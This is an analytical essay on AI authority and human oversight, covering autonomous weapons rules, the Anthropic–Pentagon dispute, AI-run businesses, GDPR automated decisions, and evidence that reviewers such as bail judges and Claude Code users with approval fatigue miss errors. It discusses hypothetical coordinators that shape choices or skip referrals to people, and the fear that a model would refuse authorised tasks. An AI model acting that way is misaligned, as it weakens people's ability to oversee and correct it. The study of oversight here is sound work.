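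International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. A central difficulty, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), is that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a final report containing elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners then urged governments to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

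About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *ΟΗΕ* (InfoCom, 2026). The governments' conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they have two years to develop an instrument and that the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so some observers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere.

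The International Committee of the Red Cross, a leading supporter of prohibition, wants to ban only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This would leave room for a predictable system that shoots down incoming missiles without a human decision before every shot.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who may set a limit

In 2026 a dispute over two contract terms raised the question of whether a supplier may set such limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*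 (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

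Officials argue that a private company should not control how the armed forces conduct lawful operations. Anthropic's executives, unlike the president, do not answer to voters, and Hegseth accused them of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

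Anthropic accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the limits concern broad areas of use, not individual operations. He argues that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

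The courts have so far ruled differently on two separate designations. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. It added that the department was free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised national security tasks.

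On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Neither ruling settles who should decide how the military may use AI. The rule against unchecked power gives each side an argument against the other. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, but "all lawful uses" leaves the department bound only by existing law, and the department can rewrite its own policy, Directive 3000.09. It would be better to set the limit by statute, because Congress could debate it and it would bind every supplier. OpenAI, a competitor, also prohibits the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses,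 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Luna, Mona and Diella

Outside the military, two experiments by the start-up Andon Labs came close to giving an AI control of a business. An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco with instructions to make a profit, and another called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, a World Economic Forum article, Duet describes them as full managers that set prices, order stock, deal with suppliers and hire staff.

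The agents kept both businesses running, but Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the café's menu, and Luna struggled to set prices that suited demand. Duet attributes such failures partly to loosely defined goals and insufficient oversight. A purchasing limit might have reduced Mona's mistake, but it would not have made the agent better at planning a menu.

Neither Luna nor Mona held legal authority of its own. Software is not a legal person in California or Sweden, so a lease or an employment contract must be in the name of a person or a company. Their mandates were open-ended but not autonomous, because people chose the goal and could end the experiment.

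Albania gave an AI the title of minister but little legal authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement. He promised it would rid public tenders of corruption. But the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with him.

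The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and its members disrupted the parliamentary session in which Diella appeared on video. At the launch, the government gave no details of how people would oversee the system. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging. The investigation shows the weakness in calling software incorruptible, since its decisions depend on the people who choose its data, write its instructions and control access to it, though it is not evidence that anybody manipulated Diella. The title also made responsibility harder to see, because a company that lost a contract might blame Diella when Rama was legally answerable.

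### Objections to fixed prohibitions

Critics say that prohibitions are too vague to apply. This is a fair complaint about terms like "mass surveillance" and "appropriate" human judgment, since somebody has to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". The call to Anthropic that Michael described would have left the supplier to judge such questions in the middle of an operation. Institutions can avoid much of this problem by prohibiting specific actions. For example, "The coordinator may not edit its own permissions" is easy to understand and test. For terms that remain unclear, institutions can name in advance who will interpret them, preferably someone other than the supplier or the user.

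The objection that prohibitions lead to avoidable deaths is harder to answer. Suppose that doctors in the region make 60 last-bed decisions a year and 20 of the patients involved die. If the coordinator could reduce this to 18, a ban would result in two more deaths a year. The authority could not easily confirm the reduction, because a trial with conventional error limits would need about 6,000 decisions, which would take the region a century. But hospitals across a country could pool their cases and find out much sooner. Letting the coordinator advise the doctor might prevent some of those deaths, although Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made poor use of advice from AI.

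Defenders of a human author must therefore either accept that their rule may lead to more deaths or make exceptions when the evidence is strong enough, in which case the prohibition is no longer fixed. The ban on autonomous mandates has a much smaller downside, because letting people revoke a coordinator's authority does not reduce the number of patients it can save, unless they revoke it wrongly.

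The last objection is that anyone who accepts a limit loses to a competitor who does not. The Pentagon dispute supports this objection when a single company sets the limit. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move its classified work to other systems. If one supplier refuses a use, the customer may get the technology from another supplier and use it the same way.

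A rule that binds all competitors avoids this problem but is difficult to agree on and enforce. States agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same convention as the current talks. An inspector can recognise such a laser more easily than a software setting that lets a drone fire without approval, and armies may expect a greater advantage from autonomy. This objection is therefore strongest against a ban on autonomous weapons. It is weak against a health authority's refusal to let its coordinator rewrite its own permissions, because no rival can take the authority's patients by being less careful.

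## When advice becomes the decision

All four views let a coordinator give advice. If duty managers accept almost everything it proposes, the coordinator may in practice have much of the authority that its mandate withholds, even though that authority seems to stay with the people it advises.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data.

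An organisation might try to avoid these duties by calling its output a recommendation. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered this argument from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

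The Court had to say whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. It examined three conditions:

- *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
- *The decision must be solely automated.* SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means evaluating a person from their data.
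- *It must affect the person significantly.* According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The score met all three, so SCHUFA itself had made a decision. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the score, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

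A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling sets no percentage for "strong" reliance. The result might be different if lenders often approved people with low scores.

Suppose the coordinator's vendor scores each patient's fitness to travel, and an independent hospital turns away almost everyone who scores below 0.6. After SCHUFA, the score would probably count as a decision even if the parties call it advice in their contract. The ruling is harder to apply if the health authority both runs the coordinator and employs the duty managers. The authority itself could then explain the ranking. The dispute would be about whether a manager contributes enough to keep the decision from being solely automated, and the Court did not specify how much that is.

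Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026, by the digital rights network EDRi). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until the member states and Parliament agree on a new text.

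### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations may make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, but significant decisions that use health data remain restricted, so the reform gives the transfer coordinator little new freedom.

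The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). A duty manager would have to consider the data behind a proposal, understand the coordinator's limitations, and have the authority to choose another hospital before the patient moves. She would have to do this for every patient, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

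This affects both control by advance limits and staged authority. If the coordinator acts alone within limits set by the board, or managers check only one transfer in ten, the ICO would regard the unchecked transfers as solely automated, however carefully people wrote the limits. These transfers can still be lawful, but where one significantly affects a patient, the authority would need safeguards and, because the transfer uses health data, either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or contract.

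The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects the code that follows to carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers, most of which described their recruitment software as decision support. But many of the tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Because these employers did not think they were automating decisions, they had not introduced the safeguards the law requires.

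### How the coordinator shapes a choice

A manager could meet all the ICO's criteria and still decide very little, because the coordinator shapes the choice before it reaches her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, for instance when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, so the options people then see are not neutral.

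Much of this power lies in choosing which cases people review. Suppose 260 patients a day would benefit from a move, and the coordinator proposes 200. A manager could study all 200 and still have no say over the other 60, who stay where they are. Nobody has refused these patients anything, so they do not know there is anything to contest. In recruitment, the ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and has eligible candidates take an assessment. If 10,000 people took it and recruiters read only the best 500 results, the software would in effect have rejected the other 9,500. The ICO found that efficiency and real human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected candidates.

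Some filters, however, give the software no power. When software screens out applicants who lack the legal right to work, the ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software is only applying a fixed rule that a person chose. Likewise, a coordinator that removes hospitals without a dialysis unit from a dialysis patient's list exercises no judgment of its own.

The coordinator does exercise judgment when it ranks the remaining hospitals. For the elderly man whose wife cannot drive, it might list three, with the one ninety kilometres away at the top. A hospital near his home will have a bed tomorrow morning, but it ranks fourth because the coordinator gives more weight to speed, and the screen shows only three. The manager can reject the first suggestion and feel that she has used her discretion without having seen the best option.

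Defaults matter most when people are busy, because whoever chose the default has already decided what happens in most cases. Suppose a patient transfer goes ahead unless a manager objects within ten minutes. If thirty requests arrive at once and each takes five minutes to review, she can review only two in time, and the other 28 patients move without a human decision. If the default were to wait, those 28 would stay until she reached them.

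The coordinator also writes the reasons for its proposals. It could describe the move as "specialist ward, bed available now" or as "ninety kilometres from a wife who visits every day". Both are accurate, but a manager might decide differently depending on which one they read. Current models write fluently and persuasively, so a manager may find a one-sided case more convincing than a complete but clumsy one. One remedy is to have the coordinator give the best reason against its own proposal, although it would still be choosing that reason.

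Finally, the coordinator may decide when to ask a person. Its mandate requires it to refer journeys over ninety minutes and any objection from a patient. Ordinary software can check the journey time, but somebody has to interpret what a patient says. If the man says that he "would rather stay near home", the coordinator could treat this as an objection and call the manager, or it could note a preference and book the ambulance without the manager learning that there was a question.

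### The argument from military targeting

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents can displace human judgment even when a person approves every strike. Her main example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. She considers agents built on large language models, which can act on plain-language orders. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent could choose which sensors to use, decide how much to trust each one and judge when it had enough evidence.

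Older systems asked for human input at points their developers had fixed. An agent can choose to gather more evidence instead, and it interprets its instructions about when to ask. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals, can change their priority, and draws on its memory of earlier events. Davidovic argues that these features move two kinds of authority from people to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices.

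Her argument against relying on the final approval has four steps:

1. Human judgment must at least form part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred.
2. Which target an army strikes depends mainly on the intentions behind the mission and on the data that identify possible targets.
3. The agents would process both.
4. The judgment of the person who approves the strike therefore explains too little of the outcome to serve its purpose.

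She compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer mentioned his gun but not the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers two other places for human judgment. One is the design and testing of the agent, but she thinks judgment at that stage is too remote from the outcome if the agent keeps changing its plan. The other is monitoring the agent as it works, but it would process so much so quickly that people would need another AI to help them, and that AI would have to interpret events too. She also warns that a final human sign-off may be "little more than window-dressing". She thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic, and recommends better testing and some controls that no language model interprets.

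This is an argument about what such agents would do, not a study of armies using them. Davidovic writes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. Her fourth step can also be challenged, because generals have always relied on staff officers to select what goes into a briefing, and most people would still say the general made the decision. Davidovic could answer that a general can question those officers and hold them responsible, whereas an agent's opacity makes it much harder to assign responsibility.

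### How far the argument carries to civilian decisions

Davidovic compares battlefield data fusion to fraud detection at a bank, where software combines a customer's transactions, location and credit records into one picture of risk. An analyst who freezes an account based on that picture is in much the same position as the prosecutor. But the customer will soon notice and can explain that she is on holiday, an opportunity the target of an air strike usually doesn't have.

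The argument therefore carries over best where the person deciding has no other way to learn what the system left out, or learns it too late. A duty manager with five minutes can phone the ward, where a nurse may mention the patient's wife. During a surge she may not have time to call. She has no reason to call about the 60 patients who never appear on her screen. The coordinator's power over those patients is close to what Davidovic describes, though the stakes are lower and staff can still move a patient the next day.

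*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* (Santoro, 2026) makes a similar argument about civilian government. Santoro imagines a city whose AI system balances costs, environmental targets and performance. Over time it directs investment towards successful neighbourhoods and sends more police to places with many recorded incidents, which leads to even more being recorded there. No single decision is clearly wrong, and officials who review the results cannot see the weightings that produced them. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible outcomes when the important choices were made earlier, in the system's design.

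Santoro puts more emphasis than Davidovic on the people who set a system's objectives. If the health authority's board decides that daily family visits justify twenty extra minutes in an ambulance, the board has authority over that trade-off, and patients can ask it to reconsider. If the coordinator is told to find "a suitable bed" and works out its own figure, no person has made the choice. Santoro wants officials to authorise such trade-offs before a system starts work, which would return some of this power to people without requiring them to approve more cases.

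### What an override rate can show

An institution might check whether its staff really decide by counting how often they depart from the advice. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Officials could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government later abolished the profiling.

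The figure looks like proof of rubber-stamping, and it does show that the program's first answer was nearly always the final one. It does not show whether officials examined that answer. In the terms of the earlier veto calculation (the shares of proposals that are wrong, *e*, of errors corrected, *c*, and of sound proposals spoiled, *f*), the override rate is

r = e · c + (1 − e) · f

One known number cannot determine three unknown ones. In 10,000 cases, a rate of 0.58% means 58 changes, which could come about in very different ways:

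| Wrong proposals | Errors corrected | Sound proposals spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 58 | 0 | 1,942 |
| 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 |

In the first row, careful reviewers receive excellent advice. In the second, there are many errors and reviewers miss nearly all of them, and in the third, reviewers only do harm. A high rate is no easier to interpret, because a manager may often choose between the three hospitals on her screen and never see the fourth. The rate also excludes patients whose cases the coordinator did not bring up.

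In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated (summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*). It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. If managers must justify overrides in writing but not approvals, their override rate may be low because they want to avoid the paperwork.

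The health authority could learn more by giving managers a random sample of cases without the coordinator's proposal. If they choose a different hospital from the coordinator in 15% of these cases but override it in only 0.58% of ordinary ones, the proposal is changing many of their choices. To tell whether those changes are improvements, the authority would still need to know which hospital was right. It should also give some of the same cases to two managers separately, because if they disagree with each other 15% of the time, their disagreement with the coordinator is weak evidence of the quality of its advice.

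## Whether human reviewers catch a coordinator's errors

An override rate does not show whether reviewers catch mistakes, so researchers have to count the mistakes. They can plant errors, use questions with known answers, or compare decisions with what happened afterwards. They also need to count the good proposals that reviewers spoil.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the transfer coordinator makes 200 proposals in a day and 4% of them, or 8, are wrong. A duty manager catches half of these, which leaves 4. She also wrongly overturns 3% of the 192 good proposals, which adds about 6 errors. The total is about 10 errors, compared with 8 without review.

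Fairly small changes reverse this result. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9.8 |
| The manager wrongly overturns 1% of good proposals, not 3% | 8 | 5.9 |
| She catches 80% of the errors, not half | 8 | 7.4 |
| The coordinator is wrong 10% of the time, not 4% | 20 | 15.4 |
| She reviews only 50 doubtful proposals, which include 6 of the 8 errors | 8 | 6.3 |

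With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even when the manager catches 72% of the errors, or when the coordinator's error rate reaches 5.7%. The result in the last row is possible only if somebody can tell which proposals are doubtful. If the manager reviewed 50 randomly chosen proposals, they would contain about 2 of the errors, and the day would end with 8.4 errors.

These counts give every error the same weight. In the original example the manager removes 4 errors and adds 5.8, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are on average at least about one and a half times as harmful as those she adds. That is plausible if she stops a dialysis patient from going to a hospital without a dialysis unit, and her own mistakes only make some journeys longer. Some of her unnecessary overrides may also do no harm, because the second hospital is as good as the first.

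### Judges and risk scores

Much of the older evidence comes from US courts, where judges have used algorithmic risk scores for years. Simple statistical tools produce these scores, so the results are better evidence about human reviewers than about current AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes two laboratory experiments from 2019. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the other, advice made participants more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

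*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most informative study of real decisions. It covers about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, they were supposed to release most defendants while minimising "pretrial misconduct", which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

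Measuring the judges' accuracy is difficult because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out who was right. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, so their cases help to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

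The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

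A duty manager might do better than most of these judges because she can phone the ward. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. The manager's decisions are also harder to score, because a good transfer has to meet several aims, while the bail decisions had only one.

Advice can change a reviewer's decision without changing her opinion of the case. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges worrying less about making a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. A manager who expects to be blamed only when she overrides a coordinator has a similar reason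 to approve its decisions.

Overrides can also change who bears the errors. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores, cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened racial disparities in release. In Virginia, by contrast, a tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and they reduced the harm by departing from it.

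### The hiring and lending experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether reviewers stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

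The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to work with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to work with a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals in general terms that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

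This happened even though the professionals gave the advice little weight. When the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. For the health authority, this implies that a manager can reject many of the coordinator's proposals and still be influenced by the rest, so frequent disagreement does not protect patients from the coordinator's biases.

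The experiment cannot fully separate failing to notice discrimination from accepting it. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, so those who followed the generic one may have done so for the money. The 13 participants interviewed later tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

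Other research on public decisions also gives little evidence that people obey software blindly. In experiments on evaluating teachers, participants did not give an algorithm's prediction undue weight over conflicting evidence. One experiment with 904 people found that they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The same pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. They were tested soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the publicity may have made the civil servants more careful.

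### Reviewing language models

Language models are harder to review than risk scores because they can produce arguments for their answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on which an early version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, and then all participants could question it freely.

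Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. Such a gain is easily lost, partly because the model is right more often than it is wrong. If a model is right three times out of four, a method that lowers reviewers' accuracy by one percentage point when the model is right must raise it by three points when the model is wrong to break even. For a coordinator that is right 96% of the time, the method must raise it by 24 points.

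In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A manager who spends longer reviewing a proposal may therefore become more certain without being right more often.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier, more hopeful experiment and found that people had probably helped because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, though it should last longer when people know about circumstances that nobody has recorded, such as a wife's daily visits.

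Explanations have also had mixed results. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. With language models, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

### What users of a coding agent approve

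Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It describes the problem as "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention after enough requests. By August 2026, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

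An approval rate has the same weakness as an override rate, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore tested reviewers with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

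Anthropic ran this test itself and published it to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also does not report how often they refused safe commands, so the test supplies a rate for catching errors but not for rejecting good proposals. A duty manager who caught 13.6% of the coordinator's 8 daily errors would catch about one, so her review would do more harm than good if she spoiled more than about one good proposal a day.

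The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, because there are many ways to write a program, but people seem to pay more attention when they judge a whole course of action. This is another reason for managers to approve the choice of hospital but not every step leading up to it.

Experienced users are less likely than new users to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

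Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The numbers fit that interpretation, although someone who approves every action also has less need to interrupt. Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show how many errors went unnoticed.

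Anthropic warns that its findings may not hold outside software. A programmer can test the code by running it and can usually restore an earlier version. She also chose the goal and is affected by the result. The duty manager reviews decisions about patients she has never met, and she cannot simply undo an ambulance's journey once it has left. Coding data therefore cannot predict what share of errors she would catch.

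The findings on programmers give other institutions two reasons for concern. Programmers pay less attention over a long series of requests, and other reviewers probably do too. People also supervise less closely as tasks become harder. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. A hospital could easily end up with staff who sign off every taxi booking but don't follow a transfer that involves four wards and two ambulances.

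### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many policies require a person to oversee an algorithm, on the assumption that this makes the algorithm safe to use. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people cannot reliably perform the required oversight, and that these policies give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy.

Two US state supreme courts, Indiana's in 2010 and Wisconsin's in *Loomis* in 2016, accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges would keep their discretion over how to use them. The Indiana court deferred to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges". Neither court had evidence like the later bail study, which found that most judges used their discretion badly. Bail is a narrower decision than sentencing, so the study does not prove the courts wrong, but it shows that they relied on an assumption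 somebody should have tested.

A health authority could make the same mistake. If a vendor offers a coordinator that gets 10% of transfers wrong, the board might accept it because a manager will sign off on every proposal. On the figures used earlier, the manager would miss 10 of the day's 20 errors and add about 5 of her own. Her signature would also give everyone a reason to stop asking about these errors.

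Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the system goes into service.

Whether a coordinator makes fewer errors than staff and whether a reviewer reduces those errors further are separate questions, but they can easily be confused when an institution promises human review. Suppose tests show 12 errors a day when staff arrange transfers alone, 8 with the coordinator alone and 10 with the coordinator and a reviewer. Accuracy is then a reason to use the coordinator but not to have it reviewed. The board might still want a person to decide because it owes patients a human decision, but it would have to give that reason and could not present the reviewer as a safety measure.

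However, evidence collected before the coordinator is in use can go out of date. Managers who do well in a two-week trial may be approving proposals with little scrutiny a year later, and the vendor may have changed the model. The institution would have to keep repeating the test for as long as it relies on the reviewers.

The legal scholar Johann Laux also doubts that human overseers are reliable, but he concentrates on designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he borrows from democratic government, which limits officials' terms, makes them give reasons, spreads decisions among several people and lets others hold them to account, rather than simply trusting them to be wise. The health authority could likewise rotate its reviewers and have an outside body audit their decisions.

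It could also require a second manager to confirm each override. Suppose the second manager confirms three quarters of the justified overrides but only a third of the mistaken ones. Review would then remove 3 errors and add about 2, leaving about 7 instead of 10. The second manager would have to judge each case without seeing the first decision, because otherwise she might just agree with it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Laux co-wrote, divides oversight into at least three layers. A real-time overseer corrects individual outputs, a systemic overseer looks for trends across many cases and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. In the hospital example, the systemic overseer would be most likely to notice that patients without relatives travel further. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design creates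 an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so.

### Designing a better review

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that much of this evidence concerns review under poor conditions. The bail judges had a few minutes and a form, and Anthropic's testers faced one request after another. Better conditions might help people catch a larger share of errors or spoil fewer good proposals.

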